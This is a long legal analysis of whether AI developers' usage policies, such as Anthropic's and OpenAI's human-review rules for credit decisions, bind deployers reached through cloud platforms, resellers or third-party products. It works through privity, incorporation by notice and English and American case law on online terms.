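# Do AI Usage Policies Bind Downstream Deployers? Contract Notice, Incorporation and Ambiguity

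## What usage policies forbid and why their reach is in doubt

Developers, the companies that train AI models, publish usage policies (also called acceptable use policies) that restrict what people may do with those models. Most policies ban some uses outright, such as running scams, and many attach conditions to others, such as giving medical advice. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, counted 127 distinct restrictions across the policies of 30 developers. But a usage policy is a private document, and it gains legal force against someone only through a contract or a copyright licence. Many deployers, the organisations that put models to use, never dealt with the developer and got the model from an intermediary: a cloud platform, a reseller, a software supplier or a website that hosts model files.

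In a hypothetical case, a developer's policy requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" any recommendation by its model to deny someone a loan before anyone acts on it. The quoted words come from Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models. A software firm uses the model to build a tool that reads individual borrowers' applications and recommends approval or denial, and sells the tool to a lender. One clerk at the lender signs off on the denials, and one morning the clerk signs off on 200 of them, spending three seconds on each. The lender has no account with the developer, has never clicked to accept its terms and pays only the software firm.

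The clerk may have broken the rule, but a lender can ignore a rule without owing anything to the company that wrote it.

### Contracts, terms and privity

A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. In English and American law it needs an offer, acceptance, and consideration, which means that each side gives or promises something in return for what it gets. Courts judge agreement by what a reasonable observer would take the parties' words and conduct to mean, so a firm can accept an offer without signing anything, by clicking a button or sometimes just by using the service. For example, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, under which businesses buy access to Claude, take effect when the customer first consents electronically or first uses the services, whichever is earlier.

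A term is a provision of a contract. Some terms are promises, such as the promise to pay fees. Others grant a permission or fix where the parties must take a dispute. Much of what a company publishes is not a term. Klyman contrasts usage policies with model cards, the information sheets that developers release alongside a model. A card may list certain uses as out of scope, but licences and terms of service do not generally refer to it, so a user who ignores the card breaks no contract. A text becomes part of a contract through incorporation, and Anthropic attempts this in its commercial terms by naming and adopting the usage policy.

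Most of the trouble here comes from privity, the rule that a contract places duties only on its parties. If the software firm promises the developer that a qualified person will review every loan denial, that promise binds the software firm but not the lender. English and American law both sometimes let an outsider claim a benefit under someone else's contract, but neither lets two companies put a third under a duty just by agreeing that it has one.

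Anthropic's commercial terms show how a contract's wording can cover someone who is not in privity. One clause allows the "Customer and its Users" to use the services only in compliance with the usage policy, and the definition of "Users" includes the customer's own customers. If the software firm had bought access on these terms, the lender would be a User. But a later clause provides that the terms bind the parties and their permitted successors, and the lender is neither. The sensible reading is that the software firm answers to Anthropic for what the lender does. The compliance clause does not make the lender answerable to Anthropic, even though Anthropic addresses the policy to everyone who submits inputs to its products.

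### What the policies contain

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) in force since 12 November 2026 has three parts. One of them, the Universal Usage Standards, applies to every user and every use. Its fifteen headings cover weapons, child safety, surveillance, deceptive campaigns and fraud, among other subjects, and most of the entries are absolute bans. For instance, a police force that uses Claude to suggest whom to arrest breaks the policy even if an officer carefully checks the suggestion.

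The loan example belongs to the second part, the High-risk Use Case Requirements. These allow a use on conditions. Anthropic lists eleven areas in which a model's recommendation can damage someone's life, among them credit, insurance, housing and employment, and it attaches two controls to recommendations there. A qualified person must review the recommendation, with authority to change it, and the affected individual must learn that AI produced it. "Qualified" means having the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, plus a licence where the law demands one. (A further control deals with models that operate physical equipment.)

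The credit entry covers approving or denying a loan, setting its amount or rate, and producing a creditworthiness assessment that someone uses for such a decision. Calling the tool's output a score therefore does not help the lender. The lender would have a better argument if the model applied a fixed formula that involved no judgement about the applicant, because Anthropic exempts that. Anthropic also waives human review for a few decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim. Loan approvals are not on that list, so on the policy's wording the lender needs a reviewer for the loans it grants as well as for those it refuses.

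The third part, the Additional Use Case Guidelines, contains rules for particular kinds of product. For example, a chatbot that talks to the public must disclose that it is an AI, and products that serve children must follow extra rules.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November 2026, have no separate high-risk part. Their five headings cover protecting people, privacy, young people, "empowering" people, and the training of other models. The rule on loans is a single entry under the fourth heading, which forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and lists credit among those areas. It does not use the word "meaningfully" or require the reviewer to be qualified. A lender whose tool ran on an OpenAI model could at least argue that a person had looked at each of the 200 files. OpenAI also requires businesses to get its approval before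 giving third parties direct access to its models, but it exempts applications that only use a model to power their features, as the loan tool does.

Such differences are normal because each developer writes its policy alone. When Klyman compared policies in the spring of 2024, 26 of the 30 explicitly prohibited disinformation and only eight mentioned medical advice. A direct customer may also struggle to work out which terms apply. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) gives the example of Google, which has terms for the Gemini API, broader terms for all its APIs, and a separate prohibited-use policy for generative AI. A lender two steps down the chain may not even know which developer's model it is using.

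There is some evidence that deployers do not follow these rules closely. *Machine Learning in the Wild* (Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of 173 open-source GitHub projects in areas that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk. In 45 of them, a model's output drove a decision, and 25 of those 45 potentially broke the terms of a model they used. The rule most often at issue was OpenAI's requirement of human review, which 14 projects appeared to breach. The sample is small and contains no commercial products, and someone reading code cannot see whether a person checks the results outside the program. More importantly, the study did not examine whether the people running the software had ever agreed to the terms.

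*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports substantial doubts in the existing literature about whether usage policies work or can be enforced. Klyman has doubts partly because developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, and partly because they sign custom agreements with cloud platforms and other distributors. Outsiders cannot tell how far those agreements change the published policy.

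### Forbidding a use and excluding a liability

A usage policy is easy to confuse with an exclusion term, which removes or limits a liability or a benefit. Anthropic's commercial terms contain both. One clause adopts the usage policy and so limits what the customer may do. If the customer goes beyond those limits, Anthropic can complain. Another clause, an exclusion term, rules out damages for lost profits and caps most other claims at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. It does not restrict anyone's conduct, and it applies when something has gone wrong and the customer wants compensation.

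In the example, the developer would rely on the use restriction if it wanted to cut off the software firm because of the lender's three-second reviews. It would rely on the exclusion term if the model began to misread applications and the software firm sued over the customers it lost.

Some terms are hard to classify as either prohibitions or disclaimers. Arshid and colleagues counted five projects as potentially violating a sentence in Google's Gemini terms that tells users not to rely on the service for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. A lawyer might well read that sentence as a disclaimer, warning users that they rely on the advice at their own risk. On that reading, the five projects did not breach it, though they would have a harder time suing Google.

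The rule about reviewing loans can also operate as an exclusion term. Anthropic promises to indemnify its business customers, meaning it will cover their losses, against claims that their use of Claude infringes someone's intellectual property. This indemnity covers only use that complies with the commercial terms. Because the usage policy is part of those terms, a customer that breaches the policy may lose the protection.

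This overlap is one reason to study the law on exclusion terms. The other is that English courts worked out much of the law on unread small print in cases where a business was trying to escape liability. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (available on BAILII), a car park relied on a printed condition to avoid paying a customer who had been injured there. Courts have applied the same rules to other kinds of terms. In *Interfoto Picture Library Ltd v Stiletto Visual Programmes Ltd* (1987), a picture library lent photographic transparencies to an advertising agency with a delivery note that set an exorbitant fee for keeping them past the due date. The Court of Appeal held that the fee was not part of the contract because the library had done too little to point it out, and awarded a reasonable sum instead. American courts have addressed the same general question mostly in cases about arbitration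 clauses on websites. How a text becomes part of a contract does not depend on what the text does, so these cases apply to usage policies with little adjustment.

The analogy is much weaker when the dispute is about what the words mean. A deployer in such a dispute would want to borrow two rules from the exclusion cases. One is contra proferentem, under which courts resolve doubt about a term's meaning against the party who drafted it or put it forward. The other is an older English habit of reading exclusion clauses narrowly, whoever wrote them. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Impact Funding Solutions Limited v AIG Europe Insurance Ltd* (2016) limits the use of both.

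The case concerned a company that lent money to a law firm's clients to pay for their litigation. The firm broke its promises to the lender and became insolvent, and the lender claimed its losses from the firm's insurer. The policy excluded losses from the firm's breach of contracts under which others supplied it with services. Lord Hodge, for the majority, held that the exclusion applied. He reasoned that contra proferentem exists to resolve a real doubt and must not be used to create one. He also reasoned that courts read clauses narrowly when they cut back a liability the general law imposes, such as liability for negligence, whereas the insurer's exclusion only set the limits of the cover.

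Allen & Overy's *Limiting your liability*, a law firm's note on the decision, illustrates the distinction with a contract to paint a house's exterior woodwork. If the contract leaves out the garage door, the owner has lost no legal right, because the painter never had a duty to paint it. A use restriction is much more like leaving out the garage door than like the car park's ticket. No general law entitles a company to use Claude, so the entitlement comes from the contract, and the restriction defines its scope. The same goes for an indemnity that a customer loses by breaching the policy, since the contract created that protection too.

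So a lender in England would get little help from arguing that "meaningfully review" deserves a narrow reading just because breach has harsh results. It could still invoke contra proferentem if the phrase is truly ambiguous, but English courts have become less receptive to that rule as well. Bird & Bird's *Interpreting exclusion clauses* reports a Court of Appeal decision giving it a "very limited role" in commercial contracts negotiated between parties of equal bargaining power. Developers write their usage policies, however, and few customers negotiate them, so a deployer would have a somewhat better argument than the parties had in that case.

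### Six questions, in order

The clerk's three seconds matter only at the fourth of six questions, each of which depends on the answers before it. Even if an early answer means the policy doesn't bind the lender, the lender may still be affected, because the developer can act against the software firm and copyright can sometimes apply to a person who has no contract with the owner.

1. Who contracted with whom? The lender has a contract with the software firm. The software firm may have one with the developer, or only with a cloud platform that stands between them.
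2. Did the usage policy become part of any of those contracts? Each contract needs its own answer. The policy may bind the software firm and be absent from the lender's paperwork.
3. Which version applies? Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the current text on 8 October, five weeks before it took effect, and described revision as a yearly event. A loan tool sold in the summer of 2026 has already outlived one version.
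4. What do the words require? This is where it matters whether the clerk was qualified and whether a three-second look is a review.
5. Does other law change the result? A statute may strike out a term that the parties agreed, or oblige the lender to involve a human being whatever its contracts provide.
6. What follows from a breach, and for whom? The lender's conduct could cost the software firm its access to the model while the lender itself owes the developer nothing.

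## Which contracts connect the developer to the deployer

Anthropic cannot settle how far its usage policy reaches just by stating it, but the policy's wording covers the lender if the loan tool runs on Claude. Anthropic applies the text in force since November 2026 to "anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products or services". That includes people who use its apps, businesses that buy from it directly, customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and "the end users of products or services integrating Claude". The lender would be in the last group.

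The previous version, which took effect on 15 September 2025 according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), was less explicit. The summary in *Anthropic Usage Policy*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, describes it as covering people who came through authorised resellers and "passthrough access". That phrase might have meant only services that forward a customer's prompts to Claude more or less unchanged, and a lender could have argued that a loan tool does much more. The new wording rules out that argument.

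Being on the list still does not make the lender a party to a contract with Anthropic, because the lender has never accepted an offer from Anthropic. The lender also does not need its own permission from Anthropic, which already allows its business customers to use Claude to power products for their customers. If naming people in a policy were enough to form a contract, Anthropic would have formed one with the users of every Claude-based product when it edited a web page on 12 November 2026.

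The scope sentence still makes clear whose conduct the software firm is responsible for under its own contract. Anthropic also reserves the power to restrict or cut off access to the model.

So the lender's duties depend on its contracts, and those depend on how the model reached it.

### A direct account with the developer

A deployer that opens its own account with the developer has a contract with it. The May 2025 text of OpenAI's services agreement is between an OpenAI company and the organisation that becomes the "Customer", which agrees by clicking a button, accepting an order form or using the services. ConductAtlas (2026) records a later version dated 1 December 2025, but the basic structure seems to have lasted. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, still supplement an agreement between OpenAI and its customer, and require the customer to ensure that its end users follow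 the documentation for the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model.

If the software firm bought access this way, the lender is in the same position as it would be under Anthropic's terms. The May 2025 text makes the customer responsible for people who access the model through its application and bars the customer from letting them break OpenAI's policies, but those people make no promises to OpenAI.

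A deployer's location can determine which of the developer's companies it contracts with. Customers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area contract with Anthropic's Irish company, under Irish law and with arbitration in Dublin. Everyone else contracts with the American company, Anthropic PBC, under California law. A London software firm's contract is therefore governed by Irish law. English cases would not bind the arbitrator, but they would still be a useful guide because Irish contract law comes from the same common-law tradition.

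OpenAI lets a customer's affiliates (other companies in its corporate group) use the customer's account, and makes the customer liable for what they do. An affiliate that signs its own order form is bound by the agreement directly. So if the lender's parent company held the OpenAI account, the lender could use the model without having promised OpenAI anything.

The person who clicks to accept also needs authority to bind the organisation, and both developers include this requirement in their terms. A junior engineer who signs up with a company card may not have that authority. In practice, a company that keeps using the service and paying the bills will have trouble denying that it has a contract.

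### A cloud platform

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers many developers' models through Amazon Bedrock. The customer first has a contract with AWS itself, which takes effect when the customer clicks to accept it or first uses a service, whichever is earlier. Under AWS's service terms, a customer who uses another company's model also agrees to the terms that apply to that model. Those terms are on one very long page, *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, where the words to look for are "sold by".

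Anthropic sells its own models on Bedrock, as do Cohere, AI21 Labs, Luma AI and Stability AI. A customer who uses one of these models agrees to a licence from the developer. Anthropic's licence has nearly the same wording as its contract with direct customers. It opens as an agreement between Anthropic and the customer, and it incorporates the usage policy in the same way. AWS hosts the model and bills the customer, but tells customers to take any dispute with an outside seller to that seller.

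A software firm that builds its loan tool on Claude through Bedrock therefore has a contract with Anthropic, even if it has dealt only with Amazon. The rule on reviewing loan denials is in Anthropic's usage policy, three links away from the agreement the firm clicked to accept. AWS's customer agreement leads to the service terms, which lead to the page of model terms, where Anthropic's licence leads to the usage policy. The firm owes Anthropic a duty under the rule only if every link holds.

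For a second group of models, AWS is the seller. It includes Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI. Here the customer agrees to what AWS calls "additional terms", and these are mostly links to the developer's licence. For gpt-oss there are two links, one to a licence and one to a usage policy. The customer buys from AWS, so OpenAI's restrictions reach the customer through its contract with AWS. (The licence may give the developer a claim of its own, which is a question about open-weight models generally.)

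AWS also sells Mistral's models, but the terms include promises between Mistral and the customer. Mistral will defend the customer against certain intellectual property claims, and the customer will cover Mistral's losses from certain others. A court would have to decide whether the customer has a contract with Mistral or a contract with AWS that gives Mistral some benefits. The answer may not matter much to a deployer worried about usage policies, because the terms contain no list of forbidden uses.

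The seller can also differ between models from the same developer. OpenAI's main commercial models arrived on Amazon's cloud in April 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) reported. The listing for one of their successors, AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*, names OpenAI as the seller and requires the buyer to accept OpenAI's licence agreement. If the software firm had built its tool on gpt-oss, an engineer could switch it to GPT-5.6 Terra without the legal department noticing. The firm would stay on Bedrock and still get its bills from Amazon, but it would now be buying from OpenAI.

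Amazon also offers Claude through Claude Platform on AWS. AWS handles the billing, while Anthropic processes the data outside AWS. AWS makes customers' use of the service subject to Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy, so these customers have a contract with Anthropic too.

Corporate groups raise the same difficulty here as with direct accounts. AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* explains that customers no longer have to enable each model before using it, but that Anthropic still requires a form before first use. A group can submit that form once from its top-level account, and the approval extends to the accounts beneath it. A lender that is a subsidiary with its own AWS account may therefore be using Claude under an approval that its parent obtained. It is then unclear whether the lender or the parent is Anthropic's customer. The best starting point is probably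 to identify which company accepted AWS's agreement for the account that sends the requests.

Google's cloud works in a similar way for Claude. Anthropic (2024) published separate terms for Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI models, which form an agreement between Anthropic and the customer, although Google hosts the model and collects the fees. Anthropic can require Google to suspend the customer. The document is old, but Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which supplement its current contracts, still treat people who use Claude on Vertex AI or Bedrock as Anthropic's customers. These customers must also follow the platform's own policies. Google is both developer and platform for its own Gemini models, so a firm that buys Gemini from Google has no intermediary.

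In the 2024 terms, Anthropic also asked the Vertex customer only for "reasonable efforts" to keep its own customers within the policy. The compliance clause in Anthropic's current commercial terms has no such qualification.

The contracts that apply on Microsoft's cloud are harder to determine. OpenAI's earlier partnership with Microsoft required developers to use Microsoft's Azure for most OpenAI services, and the two companies announced a revised deal the day before the Amazon announcement, according to Axios. Anthropic's marketplace clauses apply to third-party marketplaces in general but name only Amazon and Google as hosts of Claude. A deployer buying through Microsoft should therefore check whether the order for each model names Microsoft or the developer as the seller. The position resembles Llama on Bedrock if Microsoft is the seller, and Claude on Bedrock if the developer is.

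A developer that has a contract with a customer cannot necessarily see what the customer does. Anthropic disclaims access to the inputs and outputs of customers on Bedrock and Vertex AI, except for certain "Covered Models", whose traffic it may keep and review for safety. Amazon may run automated checks on Bedrock for harmful content, including possible breaches of a developer's policy. But neither company would learn much about the clerk this way, because the three-second reviews happen after the model has produced its recommendation and do not appear in the traffic.

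### An authorised reseller

A reseller takes the customer's order and money. It may also supply the contract, but with the large developers the customer often agrees to the developer's terms as well. OpenAI's agreement allows for resellers by having the customer pay "OpenAI or Customer's reseller", and OpenAI grants the right to use the model in either case.

Carahsoft, a reseller that sells software to American public bodies, publishes customer terms for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the OpenAI terms, OpenAI grants the customer the right to use the services. Under the Claude terms, the customer places its order with the reseller but must cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about compliance with the usage policy. That duty is hard to explain unless Anthropic has some standing of its own in the arrangement. A different reseller could buy access and sell it on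 under its own contract, in which case the deployer would have promised the developer nothing. The only way to know which arrangement applies is to read the terms attached to the order and see who the parties are.

Whether the seller is authorised also matters. Anthropic forbids its customers to resell its services without express approval, and its usage policy bans providing Claude through unauthorised means, such as services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. OpenAI forbids customers to resell access to their accounts. A deployer that buys from an unauthorised seller probably has a contract only with that seller, and so has made no promises to the developer. It can still lose access suddenly.

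### A product built on the model

This is the lender's route, and no contract joins the two ends of it.

A deployer that uses a model through another company's product often cannot find out what that company agreed to with the developer. In January 2026, ServiceNow, a large maker of business software, signed a three-year deal to build OpenAI's models into its platforms. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms. A business that uses those features can read its own contract with ServiceNow and OpenAI's published policy, but it cannot tell from either whether ServiceNow negotiated an exception to that policy.

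Some software firms, such as Hyland, point their customers to the rules further up the chain. Hyland's *Third Party* (2026), a short page of extra AI terms, makes any model Hyland provides through Bedrock subject to AWS's service terms and, where applicable, to the model terms on AWS's page. For Claude, that page contains a document that begins as an agreement between Anthropic and "you". The better reading is that this does not make a Hyland customer Anthropic's customer, because the reference is part of a contract with Hyland, and Hyland is the one buying the model. At most, the customer owes Hyland a duty to respect those terms.

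The answer changes if the product runs on the deployer's own account. Many business products let the customer connect its own cloud account or enter its own API key, the code that identifies an account to the developer. If the lender installed the loan tool in its own AWS account and the tool called Claude from there, the lender would be the AWS customer using the model and would have agreed to Anthropic's licence by the same three links as the software firm did above. If each link holds, the rule on human review would bind the lender directly. The two arrangements would look the same to the clerk, but the lender can usually tell them apart by checking who is billed for the model's usage. A separate charge for Claude on the lender's own AWS bill is a strong sign that it has a contract with Anthropic.

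### Downloaded weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines without an account and usually without a fee. The only document connecting the developer to the deployer may therefore be the licence published with the model's files. Whether that licence forms a contract or only grants permission to copy depends on its wording and on what the deployer did. The lack of an account does not settle the question, because the deployer still needs the copyright owner's permission to copy any part of the files that copyright protects.

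### The routes compared

The table shows how the lender's position would change with the way it got the model.

| Route | Contract with the developer? | Document to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct account | Yes | The developer's business terms, plus any order form |
| Cloud platform, developer is the seller (Claude on Bedrock or Vertex AI, GPT-5.6 Terra on Bedrock) | Yes | The developer's licence for that platform, plus any privately negotiated offer |
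| Cloud platform is the seller (Llama, Mistral or gpt-oss on Bedrock) | Depends on the model's terms; the purchase is from the platform | The platform's service terms and its additional terms for the model |
| Microsoft's cloud | Depends on who the seller is | The order, and the terms it names for the model |
| Authorised reseller | Depends, but often yes | The customer terms attached to the reseller's order |
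| Another firm's product, running on that firm's account (the lender in the example) | No | The deployer's contract with the software firm |
| Another firm's product, running on the deployer's own account | Depends on how the deployer got that account; yes for Claude on Bedrock | The terms of the deployer's own cloud or API account |
| Downloaded weights | Depends on the licence | The licence published with the model's files |

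## Whether the deployer had enough notice of the policy

A firm that opens an account with a developer has a contract with it, but the usage policy is on a separate web page that the firm has probably never opened. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, found online terms attached to all 86 AI tools in their sample and cite an older study in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to a site's terms.

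Few people read usage policies, but courts can enforce terms that a party has not read. An English court asks whether the party putting the terms forward took reasonable steps to bring them to the other party's attention before the two made their contract, a test known as incorporation by notice. An American court asks much the same question and also checks that the customer clearly agreed. In the loan example, the developer dealt directly with the software firm, so it has to pass these tests against that firm. The lender dealt only with the software firm, so whether the lender had enough notice depends on the software firm's own paperwork.

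### Signatures, tickets and timing

In English law, a signature can bind a party to terms it has not read. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading it. The machine soon jammed, but the small print excluded the quality terms the law would otherwise have implied. The court held her to the small print because she had signed it and nobody had misled her. A deployer that signs an order form adopting the usage policy will have the same difficulty if it argues that it never read the policy.

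The leading case on unsigned terms is *Parker v South Eastern Railway* (1877). Mr Parker left a bag at a station cloakroom and got a ticket with "See back" on the front. The back limited the railway's liability to £10. The railway lost the bag, which was worth more than that. The trial judge asked the jury whether Parker read the ticket or had a duty to read it. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because the jury should have considered whether the railway had done what was reasonably sufficient to give him notice of the condition.

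The rules from the ticket cases still apply. The Court of Appeal restated them in *Joan Parker-Grennan v Camelot UK Lotteries Limited* (2024), as set out in the textbook *Chitty on Contracts*. Conditions bind a person who knew the document contained or referred to conditions, even if that person never read them. They also bind a person who knew only that the document had writing on it, if the other side gave reasonably sufficient notice of the conditions.

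Notice also has to come before the contract is made. In *Olley v Marlborough Court* (1949), a couple checked in at a hotel desk and later found a notice in their bedroom disclaiming responsibility for stolen property. A thief took the wife's furs. The hotel could not rely on the notice, because it had already made the contract at the desk. The injured driver in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* won partly on the same ground. He had accepted the car park's offer by driving up to the entrance, so the ticket the machine then gave him, which referred to conditions posted inside, came too late.

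A developer that requires a click before issuing an API key avoids this problem. The risk is greater in a negotiated sale. Suppose a salesperson and the software firm agree on price, volume and start date by email, and an engineer clicks through the account page a week later. The firm could argue that the deal was already complete and did not include the policy. The firm would probably lose if the salesperson had mentioned standard terms at all, since few businesses would take a handful of emails to be the whole agreement.

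### Terms that need more than ordinary notice

The rule on onerous terms comes from *Interfoto Picture Library Ltd v Stiletto Visual Programmes Ltd*, and its figures show how extreme a term may have to be to count as onerous. The library sent an agency 47 transparencies with a delivery note that carried nine printed conditions. One gave the agency 14 days to return the pictures and charged £5 a day, plus VAT, for each picture kept longer. The agency had never used the library before and did not read the note. It returned everything a fortnight late, and the library billed it £3,783.50. The Court of Appeal allowed the library £3.50 per transparency per week, a tenth of the printed rate, or £329 for the fortnight before tax.

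Lord Justice Dillon held that a "particularly onerous or unusual" term needs special notice. Lord Justice Bingham asked whether it would be fair to hold the agency to the condition, given the trivial delay and the enormous liability. In his view, the agency was released from the fee because the library had not done enough to draw attention to it, not because the agency had failed to read the note.

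The more onerous or unusual a term is, the more notice it needs. In *Parker-Grennan*, the Court of Appeal quoted an earlier remark by Lady Justice Hale that "onerous or unusual" are not technical terms, and that some terms require more notice than others because of their effect. Lord Denning had once suggested that certain clauses would need red ink and a red hand pointing to them. A deployer that succeeds under this rule escapes only the offending term and stays bound by the rest of the usage policy.

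### Terms behind a link

*Parker-Grennan* was the first case in which the Court of Appeal considered how a business gets its standard terms into an online contract. Camelot, which then ran the UK's National Lottery, offered a £5 game in which players matched numbers on a screen. A software error showed Mrs Parker-Grennan two matching number 1s, which carried a £1 million prize, but Camelot's system had awarded her £10. Camelot's rules allowed only one prize per play and required matching numbers to turn white and flash, which the 1s had not done.

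Before she could play, Mrs Parker-Grennan had to click "I Accept" under a menu that summarised recent changes and linked to the full rules. Her lawyer argued that Camelot should have made her scroll through the rules before the button would work. Lady Justice Andrews thought this would only make people give up or scroll faster. She said that a trader must give customers a sufficient opportunity to read the terms, and that a hyperlink or drop-down menu can provide it. These remarks are not strictly binding, because Mrs Parker-Grennan had won only £10 on any reading of the rules. Lower courts are still very likely to follow them.

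She also said a click might not be enough if, for example, the website stays open too briefly for anyone to read the terms and complete the transaction, or the customer has to follow so many links that the terms are not readily accessible. The second example could help a deployer whose cloud platform's contract leads to the developer's policy through several other documents. It is much less useful to a firm whose sign-up page links to the developer's terms, which link to the policy.

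The judgment suggests that clicking to accept terms has less legal effect than signing them. If clicking had the same effect as signing did in *L'Estrange*, the court would not have needed to ask whether Camelot gave reasonable notice. In *Ocean Chemical Transport v Exnor Craggs* (2000), the Court of Appeal accepted that, in an extreme case, even a signed contract might need special notice of an onerous term.

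On onerousness, Lady Justice Andrews agreed with the trial judge that Camelot did not need to highlight its rules, since they explained how to win and took nothing away from a player who had won. A year later, in *Corrine Peal Durber v PPB Entertainment Limited* (2025), the High Court reached the opposite conclusion about terms that could take away a win. Mrs Durber's screen showed that she had won the "Monster Jackpot" in an online game run by Paddy Power, and the company relied on clauses about errors to avoid paying it. According to *Exclusion of liability* (2025), a note by the law firm Hill Dickinson, the judge found the clauses unusual and onerous and said that the company had not drawn enough attention to them. The judge did not need this finding to decide the case, so it was again a side remark.

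### What American courts look for

State law governs contract formation in the United States, and most of the leading online cases apply California law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set out the usual test in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025). If a customer did not actually know of the terms, the company must show that its website gave "reasonably conspicuous notice" of them and that the customer unambiguously agreed through some action, such as clicking a button.

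How easily a company can show notice depends on the kind of sign-up it used. With click-through terms ("clickwrap"), the customer ticks a box or presses a button whose only purpose is to accept the terms, and courts routinely enforce these. With browse-only terms ("browsewrap"), the site links to the terms somewhere and treats anyone who uses the site as having agreed, and courts usually refuse to enforce them. Most of the litigation is about sign-in terms, which fall in between. The customer presses a button to do something else, such as create an account, and a line nearby states that doing so means accepting the terms.

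The position and appearance of that line matter a great deal. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people clicked a button to download a free program, and the notice of its licence terms was further down the page. The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, refused to hold them to the licence. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected a notice in grey type so small that it was barely legible.

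Two appellate courts reached opposite results on similar page designs. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC* (2026), a video service lost after putting a small grey link to its terms beneath two large red subscription buttons, among other text about age limits and renewals. The mortgage-referral site in the Sixth Circuit's *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage, LLC* (2026) also put small print beneath a large button, but it won. Its links were blue, its page was less cluttered, and its text stated that clicking the button above meant consenting to the terms.

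The wording has to connect the click to the terms. ClassPass sold gym subscriptions through a series of screens. One screen read "By signing up you agree to our Terms of Use", but its only button was labelled "Continue". The next displayed "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a button labelled "Redeem now". The Ninth Circuit held that neither screen made clear to the customer, Ms Chabolla, which action would bind her. Seven weeks later, in *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), the same court also found the notice inadequate for customers who saw a box that the company had already ticked. It assumed that a valid notice would normally begin with words such as "By clicking".

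The judges disagree about how strict to be. Judge Bybee dissented in *Chabolla*, pointing out that the customer had passed three notices and clicked three times. Judge Branch dissented in *Tejon*. Judge Nelson wrote the court's opinion in *Godun* and a separate one arguing that the court's precedents on assent had gone wrong. Trial courts have also found ways around *Chabolla*. Eric Goldman's *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* criticises a 2026 decision that enforced ClassPass's terms against a customer who had seen different screens. In a non-precedential August decision, the Ninth Circuit (2026) affirmed in part and reversed in part a ruling on whether customers of SimpliSafe, a home-security company, had agreed to arbitrate.

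No appeals court has gone as far as Mrs Parker-Grennan's lawyer wanted. *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a case in which the Ninth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had found no contract because a dating site had not made users scroll through its terms.

An American customer who shows that notice was inadequate is usually not bound by any of the document, whereas the English rule in *Interfoto* removes a single term. *Tejon* comes closer to the English approach, because one of the court's reasons was that the notice did not mention arbitration, the disputed term, although the court did not treat that as a requirement. A developer with many sensitive restrictions would struggle to list them all beside its sign-up button.

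### When the customer knew about the policy anyway

Browse-only terms can bind someone who actually knew about them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the Second Circuit held Verio to the conditions on a database it queried every day, because Verio had seen the conditions after each query and kept using the database. Atkinson argues in *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) that an AI company has actual notice of a website's terms if its scraping software copies the page containing them. If that is right, developers could be bound by website terms they haven't read, by the same reasoning they might use against their customers.

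Knowledge alone does not make a contract, however. If the lender's compliance officer read the developer's entire usage policy, the lender would know that the developer wants a qualified person to review loan denials, but it would still have taken nothing from the developer on those terms. Unlike Verio, which was using Register.com's own database, the lender uses the software firm's tool.

### Whether businesses get less protection

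English courts apply the same test to business customers, but a business often knows more, so the test is easier to pass. *Interfoto* protected an advertising agency, so the rule on onerous terms is not just for consumers. In a later High Court case about lost photographs, by contrast, the picture libraries' unsigned delivery notes bound a German publisher that had received many such notes and never objected, according to a case summary from the barristers at Maitland Chambers, *Photolibrary Group Ltd & Ors v Burda Senator Verlag GMBH* (2008). The judgment, on the National Archives website, puts the claim for 1,865 missing transparencies at £1,085,100, or between £450 and £750 each.

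Those fees were far larger than the ones in *Interfoto*, but they were on the face of the notes and normal in the trade, and the publisher knew about them. A software firm that has bought from several AI developers would similarly struggle to claim that a usage policy was unexpected. It also could not easily ask for more than a link. Cooley's *The Million Pound Question* reports that the trial judge in *Parker-Grennan* relied on *Ebury Partners v Technical Touch*, a dispute between two companies, for the point that hyperlinks are enough.

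The recent American rulings on sign-up screens all involve consumers, and some of their reasoning does not apply to a software firm buying API access. In *Chabolla*, the Ninth Circuit stressed how widely online shoppers vary in technical skill, and the *Tejon* court wanted links that an ordinary user would notice, not just an expert. The software firm is an expert. It also registers an account, enters card details and begins a continuing relationship, and the Ninth Circuit expects people to look harder for terms when they do any of these. A court would probably accept a less prominent notice from an AI developer to such a firm than from a business selling to consumers.

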